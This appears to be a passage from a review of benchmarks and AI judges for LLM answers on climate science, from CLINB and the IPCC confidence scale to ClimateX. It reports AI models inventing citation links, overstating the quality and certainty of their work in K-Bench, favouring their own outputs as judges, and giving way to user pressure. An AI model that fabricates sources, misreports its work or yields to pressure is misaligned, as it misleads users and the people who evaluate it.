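The most direct successor is *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by a team that includes several of the same people. Its questions came from real users of ChatClimate, a climate change chatbot. The team derived its grading guidelines from the 2023 framework, keeping accuracy, specificity, completeness, uncertainty and tone. They told graders to disregard style unless it had serious flaws. This makes sense because most models in the 2023 results already scored above 4 on style, clarity and linguistic correctness. The change also leaves tone grouped with the epistemological dimensions, where its scores already fitted better.

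Other changes address the weaknesses of the original design. Answers can be up to 500 words long. Each question has its own rubric, so graders no longer have to work out alone what a complete answer contains. An AI model drafted the rubrics from experts' comparisons of earlier answers, and climate scientists then edited them. The scientists also labelled each question by difficulty and marked 29% as open, meaning that researchers actively debate them.

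The treatment of uncertainty is less consistent. Under the guidelines, models should convey uncertainty and mention significant contrary evidence, but the scoring bands that apply to all questions cover only tone, accuracy, specificity, completeness and sources. The rubric for a particular question can still include uncertainty. For instance, on a question about tools for modelling climate risk, answers can earn top marks on one criterion only if they discuss gaps in the data and the limits of projections. This may be an improvement, because answers are graded on uncertainty where scientists think it belongs, but it also means that the benchmark produces no uncertainty score to compare with the 2.21 from 2023.

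CLINB's biggest addition is a requirement to cite sources. In 2023, attribution was tested only in a side experiment, which found it unrelated to the ratings. CLINB requires a citation with a working link for every key point, and the grader must treat any fact without a valid reference as missing, so a made-up link also lowers the scores for accuracy and completeness. This rule strongly affects the models' Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins head-to-head comparisons. About a quarter of the links from OpenAI's o3 model were invented, and when Huebscher and colleagues removed the rule, o3's rating rose from 1019 to 1321, moving it from third place to first.

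Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the leading models of 2025 knew and presented climate topics as well as people with PhDs, and that their main weakness was now the evidence they cited. That suggests the gap from 2023 had narrowed, but the benchmark's Elo ratings can't confirm it because they only compare systems with each other. The ratings would be the same if every model had become equally better or worse at conveying uncertainty.

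*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations and finds that the benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want practical knowledge and structured explanations. The single-paragraph answers in the 2023 study leave little room for that kind of structure. *MMClima* (2026) contains more than 104,000 expert-validated question-and-answer pairs covering images as well as text. A set of that size is too large for a method that needs three people to read every answer and rate it on eight dimensions.

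There is also some disagreement about strict neutrality of tone, though not specifically about climate. *Relevance is not enough* (2026) describes a system for answering scientific questions in which one model assembles the claims, evidence and limitations, and a second rewrites them for the person asking. The second model can write in a "caring neighbor" style, which acknowledges people's worries and presents uncertainty as normal. The design is based on interviews in which people wanted answers to recognise how they felt. An answer in this style could convey uncertainty well and still lose marks for tone under the 2023 framework, which calls for neutral language that isn't meant to move the reader.

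## How raters and AI judges affect the scores

Raters in the climate study read GPT-4's critiques of each answer as they rated it. Bulian and colleagues also gave GPT-4's answers to raters who had never seen such critiques, and these raters gave much higher scores. A third group had seen critiques in earlier rating work but rated these answers without them.

| Dimension | With critiques | Without critiques, but had seen them before | Never saw critiques |
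|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.35 | 4.59 | 4.45 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.63 | 4.57 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.38 | 4.66 | 4.74 |
| Tone | 3.26 | 3.24 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 3.86 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 3.13 | 3.43 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 3.30 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.21 | 2.78 | 3.38 |

The study's main finding, that GPT-4's answers read better than they conveyed the science, depends largely on whether raters saw critiques. Raters who never saw them scored GPT-4's accuracy (4.49) slightly above its style (4.45). The average presentational score was 1.18 points above the average epistemological score with critiques and only 0.38 points above it without, so the critiques account for about two-thirds of the gap. However, uncertainty was clearly the lowest score even from raters who saw no critiques.

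One explanation for the difference is that even raters with relevant degrees overlook the faults in a fluent answer until someone points them out. Another is that the critiques biased the raters toward low scores.

### How GPT-4 wrote the critiques

For each dimension, GPT-4 received the question, the answer and a statement such as "The answer is accurate", with some detail on what that means. Its instructions were to "express your disagreement with the statement in a concise sentence", or to write "No Critique" if it fully agreed. For the epistemological dimensions it also received passages from Wikipedia, which it had to quote word for word.

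The prompt is therefore limited to finding faults in the answer. Bulian and colleagues compare the procedure to a single-turn debate, in which the rater sees an answer and one reply to it. The raters' instructions included a warning that the assistance might be unhelpful or wrong.

### Do the critiques reveal faults or persuade raters of them?

To test whether critiques help raters find faults, the team wrote 30 questions and answers, each answer with one known fault from the framework's list. At least two of the three raters identified the fault in 23 answers (77%) with critiques and 18 (60%) without them. All three identified it in 13 answers with critiques and 10 without. One answer relied on anecdotal evidence, and no rater identified that fault, although all of them gave the answer a low accuracy score and labelled it "incorrect".

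The test supports the view that critiques reveal faults, though the gain is only five answers. It can't show how often critiques mislead raters, because every answer had a fault, so a rater who agreed with every critique would have done well. Adding some sound answers, with GPT-4's critiques of them, would have shown how often raters accept a false complaint. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that critiques may sometimes persuade raters of faults that aren't there.

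They also publish five answers whose ratings fell sharply when raters saw a critique. One question was whether global warming will cause an ice age. The answer described a theory that melting ice could disrupt ocean currents and cool northern Europe, then added that scientists generally expect warming. It scored 4.6 for uncertainty without a critique. The critique quoted a passage on climate models, in which a shutdown of these currents is likely only after high levels of warming have lasted well beyond 2100, and the score fell to 1.6. The critique was useful because few raters would have known this, and leaving it out makes the theory sound more likely than it is. But the raters also selected "scientific agreement missing", even though the answer's last sentence reports the scientific consensus.

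Another example looks more like persuasion. The question was whether the consensus of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, is "phoney". The model answered no and described how the panel works. GPT-4's critique conceded that the tone was factual but said it "may be perceived as biased" because the answer defended the panel strongly. The tone score was 4.6 without this critique and 2.3 with it. Similarly, the completeness score for an answer on whether Arctic ice melt is a natural cycle fell from a perfect 5 to 2 when raters saw a critique listing statistics that the question didn't require.

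Completeness is especially open to this influence, because a critic can always name something that a short paragraph leaves out. Its score also fell the most, by 1.71 points. Accuracy should be more resistant, since a rater can in principle check whether a claim is false. But raters chose the label "incorrect" in only 4% of their ratings of GPT-4. Even if all of those ratings had dropped from 5 to 1, they would explain less than a quarter of the 0.82-point fall in accuracy, so most of it must have come from other complaints or milder doubts.

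The raters who had seen critiques before mostly gave scores between those of the other two groups. Bulian and colleagues infer that repeated exposure to critiques teaches people to find faults. The raters may also have adopted GPT-4's standards. On tone, they were as strict as the raters with critiques in front of them, and more than a point stricter than those who had never seen any. Judging tone takes little factual knowledge, so they had probably learned a stricter idea of neutrality.

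Raters also gave higher scores when they found a critique unhelpful. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that the raters didn't follow the critiques blindly, and the raters did reject the complaint about one of the answers on cows. But someone persuaded by a poor critique would probably call it helpful too, so this pattern doesn't rule out that raters followed some critiques blindly.

Both effects were probably at work. The scores with critiques are best read as the view of someone who has just heard the case against an answer, and the scores without them as the view of an educated reader judging it unaided. Even the comparisons between models depend on GPT-4 being as strict with its own answers as with other models' answers.

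### How far the raters agreed

Bulian and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with Krippendorff's alpha. For GPT-4's answers, it was 0.71 on linguistic correctness, 0.63 on uncertainty, 0.59 on accuracy, 0.46 on completeness, 0.36 on tone and 0.32 on specificity. The raters agreed fairly well on grammar but much less on whether an answer was neutral or kept to the point. All three read the same critiques, which may explain some of their agreement.

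The raters agreed even less on which faults to select. Alpha was 0.31 for "degree of certainty missing" and 0.18 for "biased", two of the most common complaints about GPT-4. Bulian and colleagues conclude that three raters are too few to judge an individual answer reliably but enough to compare models across the whole set of questions.

### AI judges and hedged answers

Many frameworks use AI judges because they cost far less than experts. A judge that treats hedging as a sign of a wrong answer would be a problem for measuring uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests for this with the EMBER benchmark.

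The main part of EMBER uses 2,000 answers that people have marked as right or wrong, all to general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote each answer twice, once with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and once with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The factual content stayed the same, and human annotators checked that the new versions sounded natural. An AI judge then saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was right. The table shows how often five judges accepted right answers originally written by GPT-4.

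| Judge | Original answer | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Adding a hedge made GPT-4o harsher on both right and wrong answers. It rejected about a fifth of the right answers it would otherwise have accepted, even though it had the reference answers for comparison, and it rejected 88.6% of wrong answers, up from 82.1%. Its acceptance rate for right answers from another system, Microsoft's New Bing, fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient towards GPT-4's hedged answers.

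In a separate test, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when neither response had a hedge or confident phrase, and 88.3% of the time when only the right one had a hedge. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People given the same kind of task were barely affected. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the originals and 87.0% on the hedged versions. The sample is small, and combining right and wrong answers could partly hide a bias against hedges, which would lower accuracy on right answers and raise it on wrong ones. But most of the answers in EMBER are right, so a bias as large as GPT-4o's should still have been visible.

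Whether a judge should mark down a hedge depends on what it is scoring. "I'm not sure, but the first prime number after 50 is 53" is correct and deserves full marks for accuracy. A grader scoring calibration could reasonably object to the hedge because the answer is certain. EMBER's judges had to decide only whether the answer was right, so penalizing hedges was a mistake.

In a framework that scores both accuracy and uncertainty, the same mistake could lower a model's accuracy score for wording that the uncertainty score is meant to reward. It can also reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%. Training a model on such judgements would teach it to sound certain.

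Changing the prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The judges are all at least two years old, so the size of their bias is weak evidence of how biased current judges are. More capable judges weren't reliably less biased, since GPT-4o was affected far more than the older GPT-4-turbo when judging single answers. Two studies from 2026, described below, used newer judges, but neither added hedges to otherwise identical answers, as EMBER did.

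### Length and polish

A preference for long or polished answers would be at least as harmful, because presentation would then affect the accuracy score. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, cite research showing that AI judges have measurable biases towards longer answers and particular styles. The EMBER paper cites a "beauty bias", a preference for visually appealing text whether or not it is valid.

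In the climate study, Bulian and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a rater, with the same instructions and critiques as the human raters. GPT-4 gave ChatGPT the highest accuracy score of the seven models, although people placed ChatGPT fifth. ChatGPT also had the best style, clarity and linguistic correctness, which may have raised the accuracy score GPT-4 gave it. But both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-4 generally rated that company's models higher than people did, so the score may instead reflect a bias toward text like GPT-4's own.

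Critiques affected GPT-4 much as they affected people. When it had critiques, its average ratings of its own answers fell from 4.95 to 4.13 for accuracy and from 4.59 to 2.97 for completeness. An AI judge that scores an answer after one reading may therefore miss objections that the same model can raise when asked.

### K-Bench: nine models and three AI judges

K-Bench tests AI agents on scientific work that real users requested. Brueckner and colleagues took the opening message and any attached files from 178 user sessions on K-Dense Web, a platform run by their employer. In August 2026, nine models each attempted all 178 requests with the same tools, including web search and the ability to run code, for a total of 1,602 runs.

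Three AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, scored every run on up to eight dimensions from 0 to 10. They received the request, the final answer, a summary of the steps the model took and the files it produced, with the model's name removed. The scientific accuracy dimension covers claims, methods, statistics and citations. Communication covers structure, clarity, length and use of the right language. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

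Access to the files helps keep a judge from being misled by good writing, because the judge can check whether a number in the answer appears in the results. The judge can also see when work is missing. In 48% of runs the model left no files, and these runs averaged 5.26 overall, compared with 6.68 for the rest.

Every model scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The last column shows how often judges marked a run as overclaiming, meaning the answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

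| Model | Communication | Scientific accuracy | Judgements that found overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.80 | 8.12 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.38 | 7.31 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.51 | 7.64 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.35 | 6.98 | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.31 | 6.85 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.76 | 5.49 | 68% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.54 | 4.69 | 44% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.85 | 3.62 | 27% |

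Brueckner and colleagues conclude that every model "presents its work better than it does the work". A bias towards polished writing is unlikely to explain why communication scores are higher than accuracy scores, since it would raise the accuracy scores of well-written answers and narrow the gap. The average size of the gap is harder to interpret because the two scales describe each score differently, and a 7 for communication may be easier to earn than a 7 for accuracy.

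Differences between models are more informative because every model was scored on the same two scales. Gemini 3.6 Flash has the largest gap, at 2.26 points, and by far the highest rate of overclaiming, so its answers are especially likely to make the work look better than it is. More than half of the runs for Muse Spark and Nemotron broke off before finishing, which lowered their scores on both scales, so their small gaps don't indicate balanced answers.

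The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but agreed much less on the scores, especially for accuracy. Two judges scoring the same run differed on average by 1.47 points for scientific accuracy, 1.32 for a dimension that combines honesty with calibration, and 0.59 for communication. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54% of runs, but all three did in only 13%. For AI judges, as for the climate study's raters, judging how well an answer reads is evidently easier than judging whether it is right or too sure of itself.

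Two of the three judges were also among the models being scored, and removing names doesn't hide a model's writing style. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs an average overall score of 7.90 and the other models' runs 5.06, a difference of 2.84. The other two judges also scored its runs higher than the rest, but by only 2.01 (8.10 against 6.09). The 0.83-point gap between these differences is an estimate of how much GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own runs. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives 0.11.

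The choice of judge affects which model ranks first. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three judges, leads the pooled ranking by 0.42 points. The other two judges both put Claude Opus 5 first, with average scores of 8.29 and 8.15, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 6.40. Brueckner and colleagues treat the top of the ranking as unresolved.

The most serious limit of K-Bench is that no human scored the runs. The judges' agreement on the order shows that the ranking is reproducible, but all three could share a bias, and nobody knows where a scientist would place the score of 8. HealthBench and SciConBench, two benchmarks covered later, did validate their AI judges. K-Bench also ran each model only once per request and dropped 22 sessions because at least one model refused or failed to complete them. The requests are private, so outsiders can't test other models on them.

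### Training a judge on human ratings

*Relevance is not enough*, the study behind the "caring neighbor" style of answer, compared its AI judge with human annotators. Its system answers residents' questions about water quality, such as whether a measured level of lead is harmful. Two annotators rated 648 of its answers for completeness on a five-point scale.

This measure treats uncertainty as part of completeness, whereas the climate framework scores it separately. The argument is that readers need to know the limits of the facts to decide how far to trust them, so an answer that omits those limits is incomplete. Community members who helped design the measure were particularly worried that leaving out unknowns would make people too confident.

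That is a good reason to require a complete answer to include uncertainty, but a weaker reason to give completeness and uncertainty a single score. An answer might get 3 out of 5 because it omits a legal limit on lead or because it presents a doubtful health effect as certain, and the model's developers would need to know which. A model can also rank differently on the two qualities. In the climate study, text-davinci-002 ranked second-lowest of the seven models for completeness but second-highest for uncertainty.

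The two annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Their disagreements were mainly about unexplained jargon and poorly reported uncertainty. The annotators don't seem to have confused readability with completeness. Answers in the caring-neighbor style were easier to read than answers without an assigned style, scoring 51 to 52 on a standard readability scale compared with 36, but their completeness ratings were not significantly different.

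Automatic relevance scores, a common evaluation method, explained only about 1% of the variation in the annotators' ratings. An AI judge with explicit instructions did better, but its scores correlated at only 0.41 with the human ratings. The researchers then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on 60% of the rated answers and kept 20% for testing. This raised the correlation to 0.73.

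The trained judge's kappa with the human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.65 between the two annotators. It was trained on about 390 answers from versions of one system to questions on a single topic, so it might do worse on other topics or systems. A single completeness score can't show whether the judge learned to recognise missing uncertainty or mainly missing facts. The researchers recommend using such judges to screen systems during development and having people do the final checks before release.

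## The IPCC confidence scale as a test

The climate framework had no independent record of how certain each claim was. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, records certainty by attaching standard terms such as "medium confidence" and "very likely" to thousands of its published findings. Researchers have used the confidence terms as an answer key for testing language models.

### Confidence and likelihood

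The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for these terms. IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

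No formula converts evidence and agreement into a confidence level. More evidence and agreement should mean more confidence, but two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two terms and give no confidence level. If the support is overwhelming, they can state the finding as fact.

Confidence in this sense is a measure of evidence certainty, much like a GRADE rating in medicine. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance. Probabilities have their own scale, called likelihood:

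| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". When a finding has a likelihood term, authors may leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high.

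The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science uses both scales in its statement on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. The "very likely" range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. The best estimate is 3°C, and the "likely" range is 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence.

The likelihood terms mean that the true value has at least a 90% chance of lying between 2°C and 5°C and at least a 66% chance of lying between 2.5°C and 4°C. The confidence terms describe the evidence behind those limits. The evidence is stronger against a value below 2°C than against one above 5°C, which matters to anyone planning for extreme warming. A model that summarised this as "scientists expect 2°C to 5°C" would give the right numbers but omit the chance of a value outside the range and the weaker evidence for the upper limit.

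### How readers interpret the likelihood terms

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. The 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. They read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind in each one. One group saw only the words, a second could also click to open the official table, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

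In the two groups without printed numbers, 53% of the best estimates were outside the official range, compared with 41% in the groups with them. The errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study from 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. One group read eight IPCC sentences with the official table available, and the other read them with the numerical ranges printed in each sentence. The table below gives results from both studies. The second figure in each pair is for the printed ranges.

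| Term | Official range | Median estimate, 2009 | Estimates that fit the official range, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% → 90% | 19% → 37% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% → 70% | 38% → 48% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% → 24% | 37% → 43% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% → 17% | 16% → 32% |

In the 2014 study, printing the numbers raised the share of correct estimates across the four terms from 27% to 40%. Estimates were correct least often for the two extreme terms, partly because their official ranges are the narrowest. For example, an estimate of 85% counts as wrong for "very likely", but any estimate from 66% to 100% counts as right for "likely".

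Surprisingly, 60% of estimates were still wrong when the answer was printed in the sentence. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that people's own views about the events may have influenced their estimates. Michael Smithson, a co-author, said in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* that negative wording also made the problem worse. Some of the 2009 sentences were double negatives, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves would not become more frequent. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

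Budescu would also like the IPCC to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage, for example by making "likely" mean 60% to 85%. Ranges derived from American participants' everyday use of the words fitted about 40% of estimates by Australian and British participants, compared with 26% for the official ranges. That gain is about as large as the gain from printing the numbers. One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, told Verma and colleagues that no change was needed because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection. But people who misread "very likely" as 75% have no reason to object, so the lack of objections isn't evidence that policymakers understood the terms.

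Readers may therefore still misunderstand the IPCC's terms when a model uses them correctly. However, these experiments covered only likelihood terms, and the main benchmark built on IPCC language uses the confidence terms.

### ClimateX

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, found 8,094 sentences ending with a confidence level in brackets in the three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021 and 2022. "Very low" hardly ever appeared, so the dataset has four labels: low, medium, high and very high. The team set aside 300 statements as a test and edited those that were unclear out of context. Of these 300, 50 were labelled low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high.

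The climate sensitivity statement shows one difficulty with this method. Its first sentence contains two confidence levels, and a program that checks only the end of the sentence would record it as "medium".

Each prompt gave the model a statement without its label, explained that it came from an IPCC report and that climate scientists had rated their confidence in it, and asked for that rating. Models could also reply "I don't know", but did so for at most 4% of prompts. In June 2023, GPT-4 chose the right label for 44.3% of statements, or 47.0% when the prompt included four labelled examples. Cohere's Command-XL scored 31.0% without examples and 32.0% with them, both below the 33.3% that a program would get by always answering "high". Three college-educated volunteers with no scientific training got 36.2%.

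Lacombe and colleagues also turned the labels into numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and compared the models' average score with the IPCC's. The table shows GPT-4's results with four examples.

| IPCC label | IPCC score | GPT-4's average score | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 10% |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 61% |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 66% |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 18% |

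Lacombe and colleagues found that all three models were overconfident about statements labelled low or medium, but GPT-4 was also underconfident about those labelled very high. It mostly chose the two middle labels, and the volunteers' averages were even closer together, from 1.46 for low to 1.88 for very high. Some of this is unavoidable, because a mistake on a "low" statement can only be too high and a mistake on a "very high" one can only be too low.

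Bias across all four labels is better evidence of overconfidence. GPT-4's bias was only 0.08 of a level, but Command-XL's was 0.68, a serious tendency to overrate the evidence.

Newer models have improved on these scores only slightly. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four OpenAI models on ClimateX. GPT-4.5-preview did better than earlier versions, but the highest accuracy was 51.33%. On a test of 300 statements, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so the gain over GPT-4's 47.0% could be partly due to chance.

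### Longer reasoning and search

The original team returned to the benchmark in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) to test newer systems, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| System | Accuracy on ClimateX |
|---|---|
| Three non-expert volunteers | 36.2% |
| Keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
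| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best reasoning limit | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on other ClimateX statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% |

To test whether longer reasoning helps, the team varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a limit between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as the limit increased from 0 to 384 tokens.

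They ran the same test on the International Agency for Research on Cancer's evidence ratings for 1,053 substances and exposures. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when the model began to reason, and was 62.2% at the maximum limit.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, which is too strong. Their results do show that extra reasoning isn't a reliable way to improve these judgements. But only one model was tested across the full range of reasoning limits, and its accuracy on the climate statements rose, then fell, then recovered. The initial gain was ten statements out of 300. Extra reasoning may do little for a model that lacks the relevant evidence.

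Search had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models can judge complex claims well once they have the right evidence. A simpler explanation is that the model may have copied the labels from the IPCC reports, which are online with the confidence level printed at the end of each statement. The paper describes no filter to keep them out of the search results. A copied label is useful to someone who wants to know what the IPCC concluded, but it doesn't show that the model could assess a finding that the IPCC hasn't rated.

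### Tests that supply the evidence

A cleaner test gives the model the evidence and withholds the label. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) took 612 conclusions from the same IPCC assessment and masked their confidence levels. Each model read a conclusion and the passages that led up to it, then chose low, medium or high confidence. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were 8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o.

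This result is compatible with the one from *Don't Think Twice!*, because Lu's models had evidence to reason about. However, the passages are the IPCC authors' own summaries of the literature, and their wording may contain clues to the confidence level that follows, so the test doesn't measure how well models judge raw research.

The most recent test of this kind, *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026), uses 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which has the same four labels. It covers 19 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

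They measured exact accuracy but also used the ranked probability score, which gives partial credit for near misses. It uses the probability that the model assigns to each label:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\Bigr)^2$$

Here the labels are numbered from 1 (very high) to 4 (low), $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$, $y$ is the number of the correct label, and the bracketed term is 1 if $y \le k$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the correct label is "high". A model that puts all its probability on "medium" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "low" scores 2, whereas exact accuracy would treat these two mistakes as equal. A model that splits its probability evenly between "high" and "medium" scores 0.25.

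Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right label 52.9% of the time. A program that always answered "high" would do slightly better, because 53.9% of the claims in this dataset have that label. Accuracy figures from this dataset therefore can't be compared directly with those from ClimateX, where GPT-4 scored lower than Mistral did here.

More context generally improved the results, but some models were easily swayed by the user. When the prompt added that several researchers considered the evidence much weaker or stronger than it was, Mistral's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose to 58.6% when the prompt also included the assessment's evidence, research gaps and explanation of its confidence level. Under the same pressure, adding the evidence and research gaps without that explanation reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.3% to 19.4%.

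The published prompts end with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction. Even so, the explanation of the confidence level largely reveals the answer, because it uses the same standard terms as the labels. A model that still chooses another label is an unreliable source on what the assessment says.

### What the test measures

ClimateX measures how well a model's estimate of evidence certainty agrees with the IPCC's. Lacombe and colleagues call this "confidence calibration", but the model doesn't give a probability that each label it chooses is correct, which would be needed to test calibration.

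Having low confidence in a claim is also different from judging it false. The IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones because the evidence is weak, so there may or may not be a trend. Lacombe and colleagues blur this distinction in a side experiment with general facts, where they expect a model to rate false statements as "low" even though the evidence against those statements may be very strong.

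The task also differs from writing an answer, because a model might correctly identify the IPCC's confidence in a finding as medium and still present the finding to a user as settled. The climate framework's uncertainty rating was meant to detect this kind of fault.

### Can a model get the label right without judging the evidence?

A model could have memorised the labels. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 distinguished the four levels much better in the 2021 volume than in the two from 2022, which came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended. A perfect model's average score would rise by 1 for each step up the IPCC's scale. For GPT-3.5 with examples, it rose by 0.44 in the 2021 volume and 0.19 in the 2022 volumes. Lacombe and colleagues think this suggests the models recalled labels, although the volumes cover different subjects and models may know more about physical climate science. Newer models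 may have been trained on all three volumes, but if they had memorised most of the labels, they should score well above 50%.

Lu tried to rule out memorisation by giving models the conclusion and its place in the report, with and without the evidence, and comparing their performance. Lu concludes that the results are "not the result of pure memorization", but concedes that only a model trained without the IPCC reports could settle the question.

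The wording of a statement may also reveal its label. When the team gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements at once, it declined to label them individually and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. For example, the program labelled sentences containing "very likely" as "high" and those containing "suggest" as "medium". It was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the volunteers. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reached 53.7% after training on other ClimateX statements, which is more than any system without search in the 2025 study. RoBERTa may have learned some climate science in training, but high scores on this test are weak evidence of scientific judgement because familiarity with the IPCC's phrasing helps so much.

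The labels aren't exact either. The guidance allows different confidence levels for the same evidence and agreement, and Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment. Whether a finding is labelled "medium" or "high" may therefore depend partly on which team wrote the chapter. Exact accuracy counts confusing these two labels as fully wrong, the same as confusing "low" with "very high".

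Nobody has tested climate scientists on ClimateX, so it isn't clear what a good score would be. A score of 51% would be respectable if experts who hadn't worked on the reports agreed with the labels only 60% of the time, but poor if they agreed 90% of the time.

The next IPCC assessment could provide labels that current models haven't seen. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of its physical science volume for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Many of the volume's findings will probably repeat earlier ones, so the most informative items will be new findings and those whose confidence level has changed. The test would have to use models that have no access to search and whose training ended before the text became public.

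## Humanity's Last Exam and numerical confidence

A model taking the ClimateX test estimates the IPCC's confidence in a finding, but gives no figure for its own confidence in that estimate. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the model must give a percentage for how likely each of its answers is to be right. The exam has 2,500 very difficult questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025.

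### Questions chosen to defeat models

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a number, a term or a short expression. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles.

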